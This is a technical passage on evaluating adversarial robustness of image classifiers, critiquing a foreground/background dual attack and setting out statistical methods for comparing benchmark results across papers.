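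They also tested randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. Its accuracy on Segment-6, across three noise levels and with the same budgets as in the table, was 6.7% to 14.4% under the ℓ2 dual attack and 0.4% to 2.8% under the ℓ∞ dual attack. The paper concludes that the dual attack can defeat "all state-of-the-art defenses", but adversarial training and randomised smoothing are only two kinds of defence.

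### Was the baseline at a disadvantage?

The ImageNet-10 baseline was trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2 but tested with a background budget of 20, while AT-Dual was trained at the budgets used in the test. Tong and colleagues did not include a baseline trained on ordinary PGD with a larger budget for any of the three datasets. Their comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of treating foreground and background differently from the benefit of training on larger changes.

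A rough calculation shows how much stronger the test attack was. Let g_F and g_B be the parts of the loss gradient that fall on the foreground and background. For small changes, an ordinary ℓ2 attack can raise the loss by at most

ε · √(‖g_F‖² + ‖g_B‖²),

and a dual attack with λ = 0 by at most

ε_F · ‖g_F‖ + ε_B · ‖g_B‖.

If both parts of the gradient have size 1, the ordinary attack with ε = 2 can raise the loss by 2.8. The dual attack, with budgets of 2 and 20, can raise it by 22, almost eight times as much. If a classifier relies far less on the background, and g_B has a size of only 0.1, the ordinary attack can raise the loss by 2.0 and the dual attack by 4.0. The dual attack is then still twice as strong as the one the classifier trained against. The changes in the experiment were too large for the formulas to be exact, but a score of 9% doesn't require heavy reliance on the background.

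The paper contains some indirect evidence about a stronger baseline. Tong and colleagues tested two ImageNet-10 baselines against the ℓ∞ dual attack, with budgets of 4/255 and 20/255. They describe the baseline trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2 as only marginally more robust than an undefended network, which scored 0%. The baseline trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 scored 36%. An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1 on these images, so this second network had trained on larger changes. It had also trained under the same norm as the test, which probably explains part of the improvement. The choice of baseline made a difference of about 30 points or more, which is comparable to AT-Dual's lead over the baseline.

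AT-Dual also behaves in some ways like a network trained at a larger budget. Under ordinary ℓ2 PGD on ImageNet-10, it had no advantage at a budget of 2 but an advantage of up to 20 points at budgets above 3. Its clean accuracy was apparently lower, which also happened when Singh and colleagues trained their ImageNet network at 8/255 instead of 4/255.

However, loss-gradient maps for a few pictures show sharper object edges and a less noisy background for AT-Dual than for the baseline, which suggests that AT-Dual did learn to rely less on the background. Rothberg and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that both explanations may be partly right. Training on changes to every pixel provided most of the protection against background attacks, but training on background changes kept the clean loss lower.

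Two additional baselines would help to separate the explanations:

- **Larger ordinary budgets.** Train networks on ordinary ℓ2 PGD at 4, 8, 12 and 20, choose the best on validation images, and compare it with AT-Dual on both clean and robust accuracy. A budget of 20 over the whole image also allows large changes to the object, so training at that level may fail or greatly reduce clean accuracy. Such a failure would be evidence in favour of separate budgets.
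- **Borrowed masks.** Train on dual attacks with budgets of 2 and 20, but give each training image the mask of another image with a foreground of similar size. The attacks then have about the same strength, while the larger changes no longer fall mainly on the real background. If this network matches AT-Dual in the test, the masks contribute little beyond allowing larger changes.

All networks should be tested against the same dual attack, computed separately for each network with the correct masks. Reporting each network's clean accuracy would show whether AT-Dual gives a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, or is more robust only because it loses more clean accuracy.

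### Would people notice the background changes?

An attacker can often make visible changes to an image as long as they arouse no suspicion. A person looking at a photograph of a dog mostly looks at the dog, and may accept some grain or odd colour in the grass behind it. Tong and colleagues therefore allow larger changes in the background, as long as they don't draw attention to it. This is a reasonable model of some real attacks that a single small budget for the whole image would exclude.

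It is less clear whether a background budget of 20 meets this condition. Spread evenly over half of an ImageNet-10 image, it changes each color value by about 19 levels out of 255, compared with about 2 in the foreground. The masks also affect what people would notice. If a gaze mask leaves a horse's legs in the background, the attacker is allowed to change them as much as the field behind them, and AT-Dual learns to ignore those changes.

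Tong and colleagues checked salience with DeepGaze II. The foreground score was above 0.9 in most cases, and a moderate increase in λ raised it without making the attack much less effective. But DeepGaze II is itself a neural network, and when λ is above zero, the attack uses gradients to raise the foreground score. The attack may therefore find changes that mislead DeepGaze II, just as it finds changes that mislead the classifier, so a high score is weak evidence about where people would look. Scores for attacks with λ = 0 avoid this problem, though they are still predictions.

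Segment-6 had no such check because its 32×32 images are too small for DeepGaze II, so the researchers dropped the salience term and used only the two budgets. The Segment-6 results therefore show how larger background changes affect the networks, but provide no evidence that those changes would avoid arousing suspicion.

An experiment with human viewers could test whether the background should get a larger budget than the foreground. The viewers would see unaltered pictures, pictures with a large change in the background, and pictures with an equally large change per pixel in the foreground. They would name the object and say whether anyone had tampered with the picture. If they flagged 10% of the unaltered pictures, 15% of those with altered backgrounds and 60% of those with altered foregrounds, the results would support a larger background budget. If they instead flagged 55% of those with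 altered backgrounds and still 60% of those with altered foregrounds, there would be little reason to treat the regions differently.

The same experiment could set the ratio between the two budgets if the researchers raised ε_B until viewers flagged background changes as often as foreground changes at the chosen ε_F. They should include attacks with and without the salience term, and random noise of the same size, because an adversarial pattern may be more or less conspicuous than noise. The acceptable budget also depends on whom the attacker has to fool, because someone scrolling past a photograph may miss a change that a moderator looking for tampering would find. Recording viewers' eye movements on the attacked pictures would also show whether DeepGaze II's scores still match where people look.

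Without such data, a builder can at least publish robust accuracy over a range of background budgets, with the foreground budget fixed. Tong and colleagues did this for ImageNet-10 and STL-10. If viewers turned out to tolerate a background budget of only 10 on ImageNet-10, a reader could still look up the accuracy at 10. For Segment-6, they raised both budgets together, keeping the ratio at five, so their curves don't show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the background.

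## Comparing figures from different papers

On 100 STL-10 images, the AT-Dual network of Tong and colleagues scored 46% under the ℓ∞ dual attack and their baseline scored 31%. A reader might ask whether that gap is real, or how either network compares with one from another paper. Five steps help to answer such questions:

1. Work out how far each figure could be off because of the choice of test images.
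2. If both models faced the same images, compare them image by image.
3. Check the figures against the paper's own tables and the number of test images.
4. List the two set-ups side by side and note every difference.
5. For each difference, look for evidence that it can change which model comes out ahead.

### Sampling error

Suppose a classifier would be right on a share p of all the images that the benchmark could have used. Give each test image a score of 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p. Squaring a 1 or a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance of a single score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The mean of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For large n, the mean nearly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The 95% interval around a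 measured accuracy p̂ is therefore

p̂ ± 1.96 · √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n].

At 50% accuracy, where the interval is widest, this simplifies to ±0.98/√n.

| Test set | Images | 95% interval at 50% | Gap needed between separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 or ImageNet-10, as used by Tong and colleagues | 100 | ±9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Restricted ImageNet, as used by Chen and colleagues | 256 | ±6.1 | 8.7 |
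| COCO, as used by Borji | 300 | ±5.7 | 8.0 |
| Segment-6 | 1,200 | ±2.8 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, as used by Singh and colleagues | 5,000 | ±1.4 | 2.0 |
| MS-COCO-IC | 51,271 | ±0.4 | 0.6 |

The last column applies when two papers each draw their own sample of that size. The variances of the two results add, so the interval for the difference is √2 times as wide as the interval for a single result. If two papers report 45% and 55% on separate samples of 100 images, the difference is too small to show that the second model is better.

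The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. An undefended network got none of the 100 ImageNet-10 images right under the ℓ∞ dual attack, so the formula gives an interval of ±0, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by including the values of p compatible with the result. It runs from 0% to 3.7% for this network and from 4.8% to 16.2% for the ℓ2 baseline, which scored 9%.

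Drawing the same number of images from every class narrows the interval slightly, because the class mix no longer varies by chance. If class accuracies were as uneven as Tian and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the interval would shrink only from ±9.8 points to about ±9.3. Each class in the 100-image sets has ten images, so the interval for a single class is about ±31 points, and statements about individual classes need far more images.

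All these intervals describe one trained network. Training again from a different random start gives a different network, whose accuracy may differ by more than the test-set interval. Showing that one training method beats another therefore requires several training runs of each, however large the test set is.

### Two models on the same images

If two models face the same images, a hard image counts against both, and the comparison can be much more precise. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the models disagree. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so b should be close to half of b + c. For large numbers, the test compares

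(b − c)²/(b + c)

with 3.84, which it exceeds only 5% of the time if the models are equally good. For small numbers, the exact coin-toss probabilities are safer.

The STL-10 results of 46% and 31% imply that b − c is 15, but many pairs of values for b and c would produce the same totals. The p-value is the probability of a split between b and c at least as uneven as the one observed if the models were equally good.

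| Both right | Only AT-Dual right (b) | Only baseline right (c) | Both wrong | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 15 | 0 | 54 | 0.00006 |
| 26 | 20 | 5 | 49 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 30 | 15 | 39 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 46 | 31 | 23 | 0.11 |

The same two percentages can be overwhelming or weak evidence of a difference, depending on how often both networks are right about the same image. The last row is unlikely because the two networks would never both be right about the same image. AT-Dual's lead is therefore probably real, but calculating the correct p-value requires both networks' results for each image.

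Sometimes the totals alone show that a lead is too small to support a firm conclusion. On Restricted ImageNet, the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues led the best adversarially trained network by 1.76 points, or four to five of 256 images. In the most favourable case, it would be right on five images that the network missed and wrong on none that the network got right. The p-value would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Any other split with a net lead of five or fewer images would also give a p-value above 0.05.

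Comparing two attacks on the same network and the same images requires no significance test, because the attack that leaves fewer correct answers gives a tighter upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. For example, Croce and colleagues report that the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues differ by 0.03 points, or three images out of 10,000. A claim that the better attack would also do better on new images would need a test, and a difference of three images could not support it.

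### Several crops from one photograph

The formulas above assume that the images are independent. Two chairs cropped from one dark photograph are not, because a classifier that fails on the first will often fail on the second. Let m be the number of crops per photograph and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two crops from the same photograph. Each of the n crops shares its photograph with m − 1 others, so the variance of the mean becomes

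[p(1 − p)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If each photograph supplies m crops, and results on crops from the same photograph have correlation ρ, then n crops are statistically equivalent to n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent images. With ρ = 0.3, 300 crops from 100 photographs are equivalent to about 188 independent images, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 50% widens from ±5.7 to ±7.2 percentage points. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 100 images.

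Vaishnavi and colleagues don't give the number of photographs behind their 51,271 test crops. If each photograph supplied three crops, with the same correlation, the crops would be equivalent to about 32,000 independent images, and the interval would still be about ±0.5 points. Dependence matters more for small tests and for classes that come in groups, such as books on a shelf. When the number of crops per photograph varies, m in the formula should be Σm²/Σm, which gives more weight to photographs with many crops. For 50 photographs with one crop each and 50 with nine, the plain average is five, but the correct value is 8.2.

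In practice, a builder can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap over photographs:

1. Draw as many photographs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all crops from each photograph drawn, and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, the builder instead computes the difference between their accuracies in step 2. This replaces McNemar's test, which also assumes independent images. Borji used one object per image, which largely avoids the problem.

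### Recomputing the published figures

It is better to calculate a gain from a paper's tables than to rely on the one stated in its text, because the two can differ. Vaishnavi and colleagues state a gain of 1.7% on traffic signs in their conclusion, but the gain calculated from their table is 9.3 points.

The number of test images provides another check, because accuracy on n images must be a whole number divided by n. Borji reports clean accuracies of 66.9%, 78% and 80.3% on 300 images. The last two correspond to 234 and 241 correct answers, but 66.9% falls between 200 correct answers (66.7%) and 201 (67.0%). He may have averaged over several runs or over batches of unequal size. The discrepancy is less than one image and does not affect the comparison.

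The same check reveals a more important problem in a CIFAR-100 comparison by Chen and colleagues, where two of the models were probably tested on different sets of images. Chen and colleagues used 128 random images because of limited time. Their classifier's robust accuracy of 53.12% is 68 out of 128, and the 7.81% of DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification, is 10 out of 128. The best adversarially trained network is listed at 42.67%, but the closest possible scores on 128 images are 42.19% and 42.97%. If this figure comes from a larger test set, a paired test is impossible. The classifier's lead of 10.5 points is still slightly larger than its own interval of ±8.6.

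Results for a baseline can also vary within one paper. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Chen and colleagues' tables list robust accuracies of 40.62%, 43.75%, 44.53% and 53.52%. They also cite an earlier result of 71.29%, which they lowered to 44.53% with a stronger attack. Sampling error on their 512 images is only about ±4 points, so different defence and attack settings probably explain the spread. Anyone using one of these figures as a baseline needs to check which attack produced it.

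### Two studies of the same ten COCO classes

Vaishnavi and colleagues and Borji both tested masks on the ten MS-COCO-IC classes. The classes are almost all that the experiments have in common.

| | Vaishnavi and colleagues | Borji |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 51,271 | 300 |
| Class mix | From 21.6% chairs to 4.2% cows | 10% each |
| Training images | 100,000 | 700 |
| Unmasked versions | Square crops with other objects blacked out | Full images and bounding boxes |
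| Resolution | 32×32 | Not stated for this experiment |
| Network | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 |
| Pretraining | None mentioned | ImageNet |
| Training | Ordinary and adversarial | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Attack | Ten-step PGD at 8/255 | FGSM and five-step PGD at several budgets |
| What the attacker may change in masked images | The object | Every pixel, or the object alone |
| Robust results | Percentages | Curves |

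With ordinary training, clean accuracy on masked images was 81.64% in the first study and 80.3% in the second, a difference well within the second study's interval of ±4.5 points. But the first network had about 140 times as many training images, while the second was pretrained on ImageNet, and these advantages may have cancelled out. The class mix also differs, so the two averages would not measure the same thing even for a single network.

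The unmasked images are no easier to match. Vaishnavi and colleagues' ordinary crops keep the background but hide other labelled objects, so they fall somewhere between Borji's boxes and his masked objects. If a box contains both a chair and a table, Vaishnavi and colleagues hide one of them even in the "unmasked" version. Their comparison of masked and unmasked images therefore leaves out the effect of hiding other labelled objects, which Borji's comparison includes.

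Despite these differences, training and testing on objects cut out with human outlines did not lower clean accuracy in either study. Accuracy rose in both, although Borji's small gain over boxes could be chance.

Both studies also found higher robust accuracy with masks. The direction of the effect therefore holds for two networks, two kinds of training data and several attacks, though only with oracle masks. The size of the effect can't be compared, because the 22.8-point gain comes from an adversarially trained VGG-19 facing an attacker who could perturb only the object, and Borji reports no results for an adversarially trained network.

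Masks clearly helped Borji's undefended networks but barely helped the undefended VGG-19, possibly because his attacks were weaker. Running ten-step PGD at 8/255 on his three networks could test this easily. If masks still helped a lot, the attack's strength could not be the explanation, and pretraining or resolution would be the next possibilities to check. Only Borji tested masked images against an attacker who could change every pixel, so the finding that masks help even then is based on 300 images.

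### When rankings change

The order of the defences, like their absolute figures, may not carry over from one set-up to another. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested eight CIFAR-10 models against many attacks and found that the order often changed. The table shows five of the models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start, and NES is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

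| Defence | Clean | FGSM (one step) | BIM (many steps) | NES (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Convex, training with a provable guarantee | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% |
| RSE, averaging over random noise | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% |
| ADP, an ensemble of varied networks | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% |

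ADP tied with standard adversarial training under the single-step attack but fell 36 points behind it under BIM. RSE was the most robust of the eight models against NES but ranked fourth against BIM. Under another black-box attack, its accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 48.6%, so a large part of its lead came from the choice of attack.

The budget can also reverse the order. RSE was ahead of Convex on clean images and behind it at 8/255. Dong and colleagues also measured the smallest change that BIM needed to fool each model on each image. The median was 0.018 (4.6/255) for RSE and 0.016 (4.1/255) for Convex. If clean errors count as a change of zero, the median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. That would mean RSE was still ahead at about 4/255 and the two curves crossed somewhere between 4/255 and 8/255. Both budgets are common, so two papers could correctly report opposite rankings.

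For this reason, Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of attack steps or queries. If one model's curve is always above the other's, the ranking doesn't depend on the budget. Closely related defences may be easier to rank than very different ones. For example, TRADES beat standard adversarial training under all 11 ℓ∞ attacks for which the paper lists accuracies, though not on clean images.

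A change of dataset can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Chen and colleagues tested DiffPure and a simpler version of their own classifier that skips the step of adjusting the image first. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 44.53% and the simpler classifier 35.94%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes at the same resolution, DiffPure fell to 7.81% and the simpler classifier reached 39.06%. That gap of 31 points is far too large to be chance, even with 128 images. Chen and colleagues suspect that the noise DiffPure adds destroys the small details that separate similar classes in 32×32 images. If so, a defence of this kind might do much worse on small COCO crops of sheep and cows than on large pictures of very different objects.

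Croce and colleagues found more stability when they measured the robust accuracy of RobustBench models on variants of CIFAR-10, including newly collected test images and images from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants too. But these variants keep the ten classes, and most of the models are related to one another. RobustBench also excludes randomised classifiers, classifiers whose gradients are zero, and those that run an optimisation for each test image. These exclusions remove many of the defences whose rank depends heavily on the attack. Chen and colleagues' classifier would be ineligible because it adjusts each image by optimisation before classifying it. A correlation across a wide range of models also doesn't guarantee that two models a point apart will keep their order.

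Removing classes is a harsher test than collecting new images of the same classes. Croce and colleagues found that more robust models generally have smaller relative differences between classes, but that some training methods, such as MART, produce larger differences than others with a similar average of about 57%. Two models with the same average over all ten classes can therefore differ on a subset. The deer class lost an unusual amount of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks, so keeping or dropping deer could affect an ℓ∞ ranking more than an ℓ2 ranking.

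For ImageNet, RobustBench's code tests every model on the same 5,000 validation images, which removes sampling differences between models and allows paired tests. But these average only five images per class, so a ten-class subset would contain about 50, with an interval of ±14 points, which is too few to rank models reliably. Someone building a subset can instead download RobustBench's ImageNet models, attack them on all 500 validation images of the ten chosen classes, and count how many pairs of models (ten pairs for five models) change order from the leaderboard. If several pairs with clearly different accuracies swap, results on the subset are a poor guide to results on the full dataset.

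### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP classifies an STL-10 picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, like "a photo of a ship", and choosing the closest match. Different wording can change the answer for the same image and model, so the phrases are part of the benchmark. Two STL-10 results from such models are comparable only if both papers give the wording.

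The task may differ between papers that use COCO. A vision-language model often has to describe a whole photograph or answer a question about it. CIDEr, a common score for descriptions, measures how closely the text matches captions written by people. It isn't a share of correct answers, so it can't be compared with robust accuracy on MS-COCO-IC. The bootstrap over photographs works for CIDEr, but the interval for a proportion doesn't.

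Attacks on large models take a lot of computation, so researchers may measure clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on only a small sample. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% on the full set and 86% on a sample of 500 images, and robust accuracy on the sample is 43%. The attack success rate on the sample is 1 − 43/86, or 50%, but using the full-set clean accuracy gives 1 − 43/90, or 52%. Papers should also report clean accuracy on the attacked sample. The 95% confidence interval for the sample's robust accuracy is about ±4.3 points.

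### What a paper should publish

Most of these checks need information that takes little space to publish:

- **Image identifiers.** File names or COCO identification numbers, with the number of the object for each crop. STL-10 images have no names, so their positions in the official test file serve instead.
- **Class map.** The original classes behind each label, the rule for scoring merged classes and, for vision-language models, the exact phrases.
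- **Masks.** The mask files themselves, together with the model, threshold and prompt that produced them.
- **Preprocessing code.** Cropping, resizing, filling and normalisation, in the order in which they happen, and the point at which the attack takes place.
- **Per-class results.** The number of test images in each class, and how many the model labels correctly before and after the attack.
- **Per-image outcomes.** For every model, attack and budget, one row per image with its source photograph, true label, and the predictions before and after the attack.
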